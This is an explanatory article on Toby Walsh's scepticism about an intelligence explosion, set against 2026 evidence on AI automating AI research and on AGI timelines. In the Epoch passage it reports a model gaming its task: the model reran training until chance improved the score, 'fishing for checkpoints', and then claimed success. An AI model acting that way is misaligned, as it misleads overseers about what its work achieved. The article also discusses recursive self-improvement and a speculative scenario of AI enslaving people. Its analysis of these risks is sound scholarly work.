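# Toby Walsh on Singularity 1 on 1: autonomous weapons, the intelligence explosion and AI timelines

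## The interview, the guest and the host

Toby Walsh is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW Sydney). For most of his career he has worked on the mathematics of search and decision, and since about 2013 he has also campaigned against weapons that choose their own targets. Singularity 1 on 1, now Singularity.FM, is an interview podcast that the writer and speaker Nikola Danaylov has run since 2010. The name refers to the technological singularity, a supposed future point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer control or predict technological growth. Walsh doubts that this will happen. He does expect machines to match people around 2062, which is also the title of his book, but he thinks that much simpler armed machines are the more pressing danger.

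Danaylov's interview with Walsh would date from about 2017 or 2018. However, Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast*, the show's own episode list, does not include Walsh among its guests from January 2016 to spring 2019, and he is also missing from Singularity.FM's listings for later years. Without a recording or show notes, the interview's exact title, date, length and topics remain unknown. Walsh's views at the time can be found in the paper on the singularity, two books for general readers and several articles he published between 2016 and 2019, and in the many other interviews he gave in those years.

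### What the singularity is supposed to be

The argument goes back to 1965 and the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good asked readers to imagine an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the process an intelligence explosion. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

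I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but his short argument doesn't justify that certainty. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, or might take twice as long to design, and then progress would continue without an explosion. The argument therefore depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, meaning a system's improvement of its own ability to make further improvements. A program that learns chess by playing against itself does not improve recursively, because it gets better at chess but not at writing chess programs.

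Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In a 1993 essay, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." That period passed in 2023, but the forecast has a few years left, because Vinge also wrote in the essay that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

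The word "singularity" has remained hard to define. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, described a moment when machine intelligence "starts to run away" and a new, cleverer "species" begins to inhabit the earth. The following year's version of the paper defined the singularity more exactly, as the hypothesis that people will one day build machines capable of recursive self-improvement and that technological growth will run away from then on. It is possible to accept the first of these claims and reject the second. Walsh's paper offers half a dozen arguments against the two combined.

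Narrow AI performs one kind of task and cannot carry its skill over to others. The program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 was narrow, since it could not have played draughts or read a contract. Human-level AI can do most intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. Researchers who try to forecast it define it differently, and the wording affects the answers they get. Good's argument could start to apply at roughly this stage, before a singularity, because a machine as able as a person could do the work of an AI researcher.

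A lethal autonomous weapon needs none of this. Once activated, it selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack, and critics call it a killer robot. An ordinary military drone does not qualify, because a pilot on the ground decides when to fire. But the software that would replace the pilot can be narrow, and even rather bad at its task. In *Toby Walsh*, a short profile by the Goethe-Institut, Walsh was asked for his worst AI nightmare and answered, "Not Terminator, but dumb, stupid killer robots." It is therefore consistent to think that the singularity is improbable and that AI is already dangerous, although people who hear only half of Walsh's case could easily think him complacent or alarmist.

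### From search problems to killer robots

Walsh studied theoretical physics and mathematics at Cambridge and took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. Much of his research since then concerns problems with too many possible answers to try. The purest example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Ten variables give 1,024 assignments to check, and a hundred give about 10^30. Good solvers avoid most of that work by ruling out many assignments at once. Engineers routinely use them to check chip designs, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every formula.

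Walsh's other technical field, constraint programming, deals with the same difficulty in more practical problems. The variables might be nurses' shifts or exam slots, each with its own range of values, and the constraints specify which combinations are acceptable. Walsh co-edited the standard handbooks of both fields, and the Association for Constraint Programming gave him its research award in 2015.

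This training probably helps explain his doubts about runaway machines. If a computer has to try every assignment in a satisfiability problem, doubling its speed lets it handle only one more variable in the same time. Someone who has spent decades on such problems has good reason not to be too impressed by growth in computing power. This doesn't prove anything about intelligence, since an intelligent system seldom has to try every possibility.

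A third line of research, social choice, led more directly to ethics. It studies how to turn many people's preferences or claims into one decision, as in an election or the division of scarce goods. Podchaser lists an interview with Walsh on the podcast Cast IT, from shortly before his first book, that began with the fair allocation of donated kidneys and went on to autonomous cars, killer robots and the singularity. Software can match organs to patients in moments, but somebody has to make the moral decision, even if it is then written into code, of whether the next kidney goes to the person who has waited longest or to the one likely to live longest with it.

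Walsh became a campaigner "incrementally", in his word. In a 2019 interview with Claudia Dreifus for The New York Times, reprinted by the NZ Herald, he described reading about robotic weaponry around 2013 and noticing that few of his colleagues in AI were thinking about it. Those who were thought killer robots were far in the future. Yet remotely piloted bombers were already flying over Afghanistan, and Walsh saw only "a small technical step" between them and autonomous ones. Twenty years earlier, he said, he too had believed that AI was so far from practical use that nobody in the field had to worry about moral consequences. In 2015 he organised a debate on the subject at a scientific conference and helped to circulate an open letter. By the time of *Beware the Killer Robots* (Walsh, 2017), he had spoken at the United Nations several times. In 2016 he also proposed what he called Turing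 red flag laws, which would require any AI system to identify itself as a machine so that nobody mistakes it for a person.

Walsh's first two books come from the same years, and the first has three titles. It appeared in Australia in 2017 as *It's Alive!*, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence from the Logic Piano to Killer Robots*, in Britain as *Android Dreams*, and in America as *Machines That Think*. The University of New South Wales, in *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), calls *It's Alive!* his first book and *2062: The World that AI Made* (August 2018) his second. The first is mostly about where AI came from, what it can do, and which scientific problems stand in its way. Readers then kept asking Walsh about the social effects, so he wrote *2062* in reply. It "ignores the technology", as Walsh put it, takes the arrival of machines as intelligent as people for granted, and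 goes through the consequences for work, war, politics, privacy, education and equality. The year in the title is therefore more of a premise than a conclusion, and most of the book's questions would be worth asking even if the date were decades out in either direction. Two later books, *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022) and *Faking It* (2023), belong to a different stage of the technology.

### The host and the magnifying mirror

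Danaylov studied political science, philosophy and economics at the University of Toronto, then political science at York University. At York, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nikola Danaylov, M.A.*, he became interested in the singularity and wrote about its implications for security. In 2011 he completed a programme at Singularity University, a Californian school for aspiring technology leaders. Four years later he gave a talk arguing that the school "is not about the singularity and is not even a university".

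Danaylov, who goes by the nickname Socrates, talks to one guest, usually for about an hour and sometimes for two or three. Play Podcasts lists 332 episodes of *Singularity.FM* between 2010 and 2026. The episode notes normally give a list of topics, a short biography and perhaps a favourite quotation. The topics listed for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a guest in September 2018, range from the definition of AI and the problem of controlling it to the singularity and consciousness, which gives a fair idea of what an AI researcher could expect from the host at that time. Danaylov also argues with his guests, and he called his second conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, in 2013, the most vigorous debate the show had ever had.

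The podcast's guests have never agreed about the singularity. Vinge was an early guest, as was the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose episode is titled "The Singularity Is A Religion for Geeks" in Singularity.FM's list. According to Play Podcasts' dates, the linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed the singularity as science fiction in October 2013, and the physicist Frank Tipler declared it inevitable under the laws of physics just over three weeks later. The most famous believer to appear was the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Walsh's paper plays on the title of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computing and put the singularity at about 2045. On this view, the trend mostly brings about the singularity, and people can prepare for it but have little say in whether it happens.

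Danaylov himself emphasizes the purposes technology serves. The motto on the show's website is "Technology is the How, not the Why or What," and in an episode from late 2019 he calls technology a magnifying mirror. He was still using the image in March 2026, when he wrote, in text carried by Play Podcasts, that technology "amplifies intention" but does not supply it. On this view, a society with bad purposes will do more harm if it has better tools.

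Danaylov states his views on AI most fully in *The AI Story* (2021), a chapter of a book that he released as podcast episodes. He writes that most experts believe AI will eventually equal human intelligence, and he sees no reason why it would stop there. He thinks what happens next depends on who builds it. A military laboratory would probably produce an AI that sorts people into allies and enemies, and a company would probably produce one that treats them as customers and products. An open-source community might produce something friendlier, but given who pays for the research, he expects one of the first two. In his worst case, an AI comes to regard itself as the pinnacle of evolution. It could then justify enslaving or killing people, much as he says people justify killing 73 billion animals a year.

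This is more of a warning than an argument, because Danaylov does not explain how the circumstances in which people build a machine affect its behavior. A company might well sell an AI that treats its customers kindly, if that is profitable. The mirror metaphor also fails at the crucial point, because an AI that believes in its own supremacy, unlike a mirror, has an opinion of itself and has acquired a purpose that nobody meant to give it.

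In the years around *2062*, Walsh kept closer to the idea of technology as a mirror than Danaylov, who came up with it. He told Dreifus in 2019 that machines have no conscience and no desire to preserve themselves, and that "they'll do exactly what we tell them to do", however perverse the instruction. On that view, the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. Both men dislike the idea that the future is inevitable. "The future is not fixed," Walsh said in a 2018 talk for the Festival of Dangerous Ideas, recorded in UNSW's *Toby Walsh*, and he said it was wrong to think of technology as shaping a future that people then have to deal with. Both therefore differ somewhat from Kurzweil, though Danaylov more or less assumes that machines will surpass human intelligence and worries about what they will be for, while Walsh also disputes how the process would go.

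### Walsh's positions around 2018

Walsh held that machines may well become as intelligent as people, but that an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow. He adopted the estimate of experts in the field, who expected human-level AI by about 2062. He thought Hollywood had taught the public to fear the wrong things, since the technology of *The Terminator* was "far, far away", and that people should worry instead about the drones already in service. He wanted governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them, because he believed a machine should never decide whether a human being lives or dies. He called himself a pessimist about the short term and an optimist about the long term, provided people make the right choices in between.

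## Whether machine intelligence could run away

Walsh expected machines to overtake people, probably within thirty or forty years, but thought it improbable that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. This doubt is narrower than the title of his paper suggests. He gave six reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion must follow once machines are clever enough, but never claimed to have proved one impossible.

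Walsh also raised a quibble about measurement that has since become more important. Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale, since an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He set the problem aside by assuming that some reasonable scale of intelligence exists, but anyone who wants to measure AI progress has to choose one.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He had published much the same objections a year before Walsh did, and Walsh encouraged him to write the reply. The two disagree mostly about how strong the objections are, and Yampolskiy leans towards the view that a singularity will happen.

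### Fast dogs and the human level

Electronic circuits are far faster than neurons, and for decades they got faster as the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Walsh argues that speed is not intelligence: "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess." Yampolskiy answers that nobody has run the experiment. He says a dog that thought fast enough would have the equivalent of thousands of years to learn, with a brain much like ours. He adds that Intel's 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but would be able to if it ran faster.

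The processor is a poor example for his purpose. A faster 286 recognises speech only if somebody has written the software, and the dog has no software for chess. Walsh has the stronger argument here, but it counts mainly against people who, like Kurzweil, expect machine intelligence to come mostly from growth in computing power. Good's argument assumes a machine that can already design machines. If that machine could do a year of a research team's work in a week, its speed would matter a great deal.

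Walsh next objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Intelligence is a spectrum from cockroach to mouse to human, and people differ too, so it is unclear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are less special than we thought. Some believers reply that people are special because they alone can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes what they have to show, that we are clever enough to build a machine that could set off the explosion.

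Yampolskiy defends the tipping point with the Church–Turing thesis, which is roughly that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly what a universal computer can. Human intelligence would then be special because it is universal. But a cheap laptop with enough memory is universal in the same sense, and no laptop has started an intelligence explosion.

A better, more ordinary reply is that the human level matters because a company could run thousands of copies of a machine that did AI research as well as people do. Machines might take over this research gradually, starting with the programming, then the experiments, and much later the choice of what to study. Walsh is probably right that there is no tipping point, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because machines could begin to speed up AI research well before they match people in general.

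### Getting better at getting better

One of the arguments Walsh considers strongest is that believers in the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task, such as playing chess, with the ability to improve that intelligence. The evidence at the time he wrote supported him. "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves," he pointed out, and people had worked hard for every improvement. Humans also find it much easier to learn a new task than to become better at learning, and their scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over a century.

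Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people in every domain would, by definition, also be better at AI research. But he concedes that this is probably the strongest of the six objections, because nobody knows whether intelligence can be improved in this way. He is right to be cautious, since the definition guarantees that the machine would be the best AI researcher in the world, but not that it could achieve very much. The comparison with people is weaker because, as Yampolskiy notes elsewhere in the paper, engineers can copy software and edit its code, which nobody can do to a brain.

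Still, improving a learning algorithm is itself a task, so Walsh's distinction supports his argument only while machines are bad at that task. In 2016 people could only speculate about how well machines could do it, but now there are figures.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays out of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code with limited supervision, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. Agent workdays are a generous measure, since an agent can spend a whole day on something useless. OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, high-level planning made up very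 little of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in. The company updated its figures in November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents were finishing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failing 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models.

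A more direct test of Walsh's distinction came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) described giving two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train a language model. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of that technique's gains on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after correcting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods.

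Fable 5 made no real improvement. It repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, "purely to fish for better checkpoints," in its own words, and then claimed success. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper still fell short of its results, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. The test covered only one technique and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Even so, the models failed an experiment close to the one Walsh would have asked for.

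Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes the tasks, which range from graphic design to planning research projects and require a model to gather context and use tools as an employee would. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

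That last weakness may be the most serious for self-improvement. A system that rewrites itself must be able to tell whether the new version is better. If it prefers its own inferior work or mistakes luck for progress, it could go through many generations without improving. Agents are already useful at the laboratories partly because people there can still catch such mistakes. Walsh's sentence about deep learning needs amending, because AI now does a good deal of the work of improving AI. But the invention of better learning algorithms, which Walsh mainly had in mind, still seems to depend heavily on people.

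### Whether the gains shrink

Walsh next argues that even if a machine learns to improve itself, each improvement may be smaller than the last, because researchers pick the easy gains first. If each generation improves by only half the previous change, he writes, the system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. For example, a machine that starts with an intelligence of 100 and first gains 50 would then gain 25, then 12.5. It would reach 199.9 after ten improvements and never pass 200. The ceiling depends on the size of the first gain, so a first gain of 10 would lead to a ceiling of 120, and one of 100 to a ceiling of 300. If every generation were instead 50 per cent better than the one before, the total would reach about 5,767 after ten improvements, and there would be no ceiling.

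Yampolskiy objects that shrinking gains need not add up to a finite total. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms shrink towards zero while the sum grows without limit. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't produce an explosion. If the gains follow that pattern (50, 25, 16.7, 12.5, ...), the machine reaches 246 after ten generations and needs about 37 million to reach 1,000. Walsh's argument requires only slow growth like this, not a ceiling. Yampolskiy's stronger objection is that a cleverer machine might make more important discoveries, so that the gains stop shrinking, but he offers no evidence for this and only calls it "just as possible".

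Both calculations leave out the time it takes to design each generation. Walsh has a reason to expect that time to grow, the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. This is the tendency of a science to demand ever more specialised knowledge as it advances, so even rapidly improving researchers may only keep pace with the growing difficulty of their subject.

The best outside evidence on the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The main result, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, measured on an index of many benchmarks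 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Combined with the 1.9 estimate, that would mean AI accounts for nearly two fifths of the current pace of progress.

There are several reasons for caution. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that AI may not be improving as quickly at messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Walsh's quibble about scales applies here too, because "twice as fast" means twice as many points on a particular index, and the same models' progress could look steadier or steeper on another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)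 found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. But Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, could not explain the speed-up.

A single doubling is consistent with both of the patterns Walsh contrasted, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2. If each further gain is half the last, the pace rises to 2.5 and then 2.75, and never exceeds 3. If the pace keeps doubling, it goes to 4, 8 and 16. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but not on this project.

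Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. This is frustrating, since outsiders would need that analysis to judge Walsh's argument. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

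OpenAI is more willing to name obstacles. As agents take over more of the work, it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. If agents did four fifths of the work of a research project instantly and people did the remaining fifth at their old speed, the project would go only five times faster. Compute is the other constraint, because researchers have to test new ideas on processors, and being cleverer doesn't give them more processors. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the record wasn't entirely due to agents.

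On balance, the evidence has shifted against Walsh without refuting him. He was right that shrinking gains could prevent an explosion, and nobody has shown that they won't. But he thought AI had so far shown diminishing returns, and at least one leading laboratory has made its recent gains faster than its earlier ones.

### Physical limits and hard problems

Walsh's remaining arguments are about limits on intelligence. No machine can send a signal faster than light or measure both a particle's position and its momentum exactly. Complex systems may have limits of their own. For example, the brain size of primates correlates with the size of their social groups, which suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh admits that human intelligence may be nowhere near that limit, but he sees equally little reason to think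 the limit is far beyond us.

Yampolskiy answers that the limits may be so remote that an explosion would look the same with or without them. That reply is sufficient, but he weakens it by adding that the constants of physics might change over time. Walsh grants that physics limits electronic machines much less than biology limits brains. An explosion that stopped at a thousand times human intelligence would reassure no one, so the argument from limits is the weakest of the six.

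The argument from computational complexity draws on Walsh's own field. For some problems, such as satisfiability, even exponential improvements in hardware may barely help. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, and a computer performs a trillion steps a second. In a day it can solve the problem up to *n* = 56. A computer twice as fast can reach *n* = 57. If speed doubled every two years for forty years, computers would be about a million times as fast and could reach *n* = 76.

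A better method helps much more. If somebody found one that took 1.5^*n* steps, the original computer could reach *n* = 96 in a day, which would otherwise have required forty doublings of its speed. Yampolskiy conceded too much in his earlier work. He wrote that any improvement on problems of this kind would come from extra hardware and not from higher intelligence, but people use intelligence to find better methods.

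His reply to Walsh is more convincing. He says that a machine can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers would escape the limits. They are faster on certain problems, but researchers don't expect them to solve the hardest search problems efficiently, and they cannot solve any problem that is undecidable for an ordinary computer.

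The cases that come up in practice are also often easier than the worst case, as engineers who use satisfiability solvers know. Chess extended to larger and larger boards takes exponential time in the worst case, but in 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on an ordinary board. It only had to play better than Kasparov, not perfectly, and he faced the same complexity with a slower brain. Walsh acknowledges that AI mostly relies on heuristics, methods that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. He replies that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately".

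A theorem from October 2026 strongly supports that claim. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported that OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The theorem concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to an optimisation problem. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The theorem implies that guaranteeing anything better on every network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

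Whether this rules out a fast algorithm depends on P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most theorists think they cannot. If they are right, no machine, however intelligent, will beat the 87.8 per cent guarantee with a fast method. P versus NP is still open, but AI has come closer to settling it. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day in November that VP and VNP differ. VP versus VNP is an algebraic version of P versus NP, and theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for the main question since the late 1970s.

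Walsh was therefore right that there are limits, and AI has helped to prove it. But the way it did so weakens the argument that those limits will keep machines from far surpassing people. Searching for proofs is one of the hard problems, and no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists. Yet an AI proved a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove for more than twenty years. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, told Aaronson that the proof relied on a "completely new bizarre code" and that there was a lot to learn "from the aliens".

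## When machines will match people, and how much is hype

Walsh doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, but he expected machines to become as intelligent as people. He became known for the year 2062, but its origin is more complicated than his book's title suggests.

### Where 2062 comes from

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes an early 2017 survey of 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Most of the questions were about which of 70 occupations automation would put at risk within two decades. Walsh then asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

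Walsh took this last question from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013. He was suspicious of their sample because only 29 of the 170 were among the most cited researchers in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad abilities. People who work on general intelligence might well think it is close, so Walsh guessed that other experts would be more cautious, and the median answers show that they were.

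| Group | People | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics researchers | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

None of these figures is 2062, but the book gives the experts' medians as 2062 for an even chance and 2112 for a 90 per cent chance, according to the review site Mal Warwick on Books. Averaging the two expert groups' figures, weighted by group size, gives 2062.3 and 2112.0, so Walsh probably combined them. He also attributed the date to his survey in Asia News Network's *In the future, humans will become 'Homo digitalis'*: "It is 2062 because I surveyed 300 of my colleagues."

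The exact year means very little, because respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 or never. The survey shows only that the typical expert's even-odds date fell between 2050 and 2075, and Walsh interpolated within that range to get 2061 and 2065. The experts' 90 per cent figures are even less reliable, because they lie beyond 2100, where there was no later date to interpolate towards.

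DW's *Artificial intelligence* (2019) gives a different explanation, that Walsh chose 2062 because his daughter would then be as old as he was when he wrote the book. The Week's *Bollywood will start using digital actors predicts AI researcher* (2019) gives his age as 55 in August 2019, so he was probably 53 or 54 at the time of writing. His daughter would then have been born in about 2008 and been nine or ten when the book came out, which is plausible, though DW doesn't quote Walsh on this. The two explanations are compatible. The survey alone is enough to produce 2062, and the match with his daughter's age may have persuaded Walsh to keep the exact year instead of rounding it to 2060.

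The experts had thought machines were as likely to match people after 2062 as by then, but other people publicised the year without those odds. Adelaide Festival's *2062* (2019) called it "the year by which we will have built machines as intelligent as us", and UNSW (2018) announced that Walsh had "put a date on this looming reality".

### The case against hype

People who complain of hype about AI may mean that it can do less than its promoters claim, that it will arrive later than they claim, or that investors overpay for AI companies. These complaints are easy to confuse, but one can be right while the others are wrong. Around 2018, Walsh mostly made the first two.

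His complaint about ability was well founded. In an undated interview, Smart Industry's *AGI, artificial general intelligence, the AI bubble and more*, he said that researchers had "only made progress on building narrow intelligence". A person who plays Go brilliantly can also hold a conversation and cross a road, so we are used to treating one impressive feat as a sign of general ability. That inference fails for the Go program and for a program that reads mammograms. In 2017 Walsh still counted handling objects, common sense and understanding language among AI's fundamental difficulties.

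The survey seemed to support the complaint about dates, since the public expected human-level AI more than twenty years before the experts did. On average, readers of The Conversation also thought automation threatened 36.5 of the 70 occupations, compared with 31.1 for the AI researchers and 29 for the roboticists. These readers had found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players, and perhaps they generalised from the program's success. This can't be confirmed from the survey, because it had no comparison group who hadn't read the article.

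Walsh worried that disappointed expectations might bring back an "AI winter", a period when funding dries up because progress has fallen short of the promises, so he wanted researchers to do more to manage public expectations. In any case, he wrote that most of the dangers in *2062* "require only the stupid AI we have today", in a passage that Mal Warwick on Books quotes.

But the gap between experts and the public is evidence of hype only if the experts were right. People who build narrow systems know which problems are hard now, but they may have little idea how long those problems will stay hard. Walsh treated the early dates from the AGI conference as a sign of bias, but the late dates from everyone else could have been biased too. Experts did well on at least one question. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when they expected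 a superintelligence, far cleverer than the best human minds in nearly every field. None of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, and it hadn't arrived by March 2026.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In shorter-term forecasts, experts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the results of the past eighteen months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, made some of the forecasts himself, several of them in August 2025 as a member of a forecasting panel. Others came from AI researchers, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events.

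| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
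| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel about both benchmarks, so the typical forecast missed by even more. The mathematics forecast is the most embarrassing because it was the median of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar reward, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. Formal validation of that result could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He found that superforecasters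 and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they said would happen in six months generally took between six and eighteen months.

The timing of Todd's exercise slightly favours his conclusion. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. This doesn't account for results that beat the forecast a year early. A bigger limitation is that much of the list concerns mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced fastest. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

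AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite picture. Its anonymous editors grade the "loudest" public predictions, and by September 2026 they had marked one of five as a hit and four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Hinton's is a clear example of the error Walsh warned about, since reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. The two scorecards are compatible because the editors chose bold predictions, which expected progress too early, while Todd mostly looked at typical forecasters, who on average expected it too late.

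Paid work is a better test of general ability than mathematics. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects done on a computer. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

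Even Fable 5.2 therefore falls short on nearly three projects in five. The score doesn't separate near misses from useless work, but a client would have to check everything to find the good results, and that would reduce the saving. Models that can answer almost every question on FrontierMath still fail at most of these ordinary commercial jobs, so Walsh was right that great success in one field reveals little about others. He was also right that AI in 2018 was narrow, but that description no longer fits a model that can attempt a proof, a program and a freelance commission. No model has met the definition in his survey, because "most human professions" is a higher bar than 41 per cent of freelance projects, and many professions involve manual work.

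### When the builders expect it

The most prominent forecasts of late 2026 come from two founders of Google DeepMind. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis said in October he expected AGI within two to three years. His estimate had shrunk quickly. According to the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and two months later he said three to five. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has suggested testing for it by training a machine only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

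In November, as Digg reported, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. Legg uses the term for a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Very few people could have discovered general relativity, so a machine could meet Legg's standard years before it passed Hassabis's test. Walsh's definition concerns whole professions, so a machine that reasoned perfectly but couldn't fit a pipe or lift a patient might take much longer to satisfy it.

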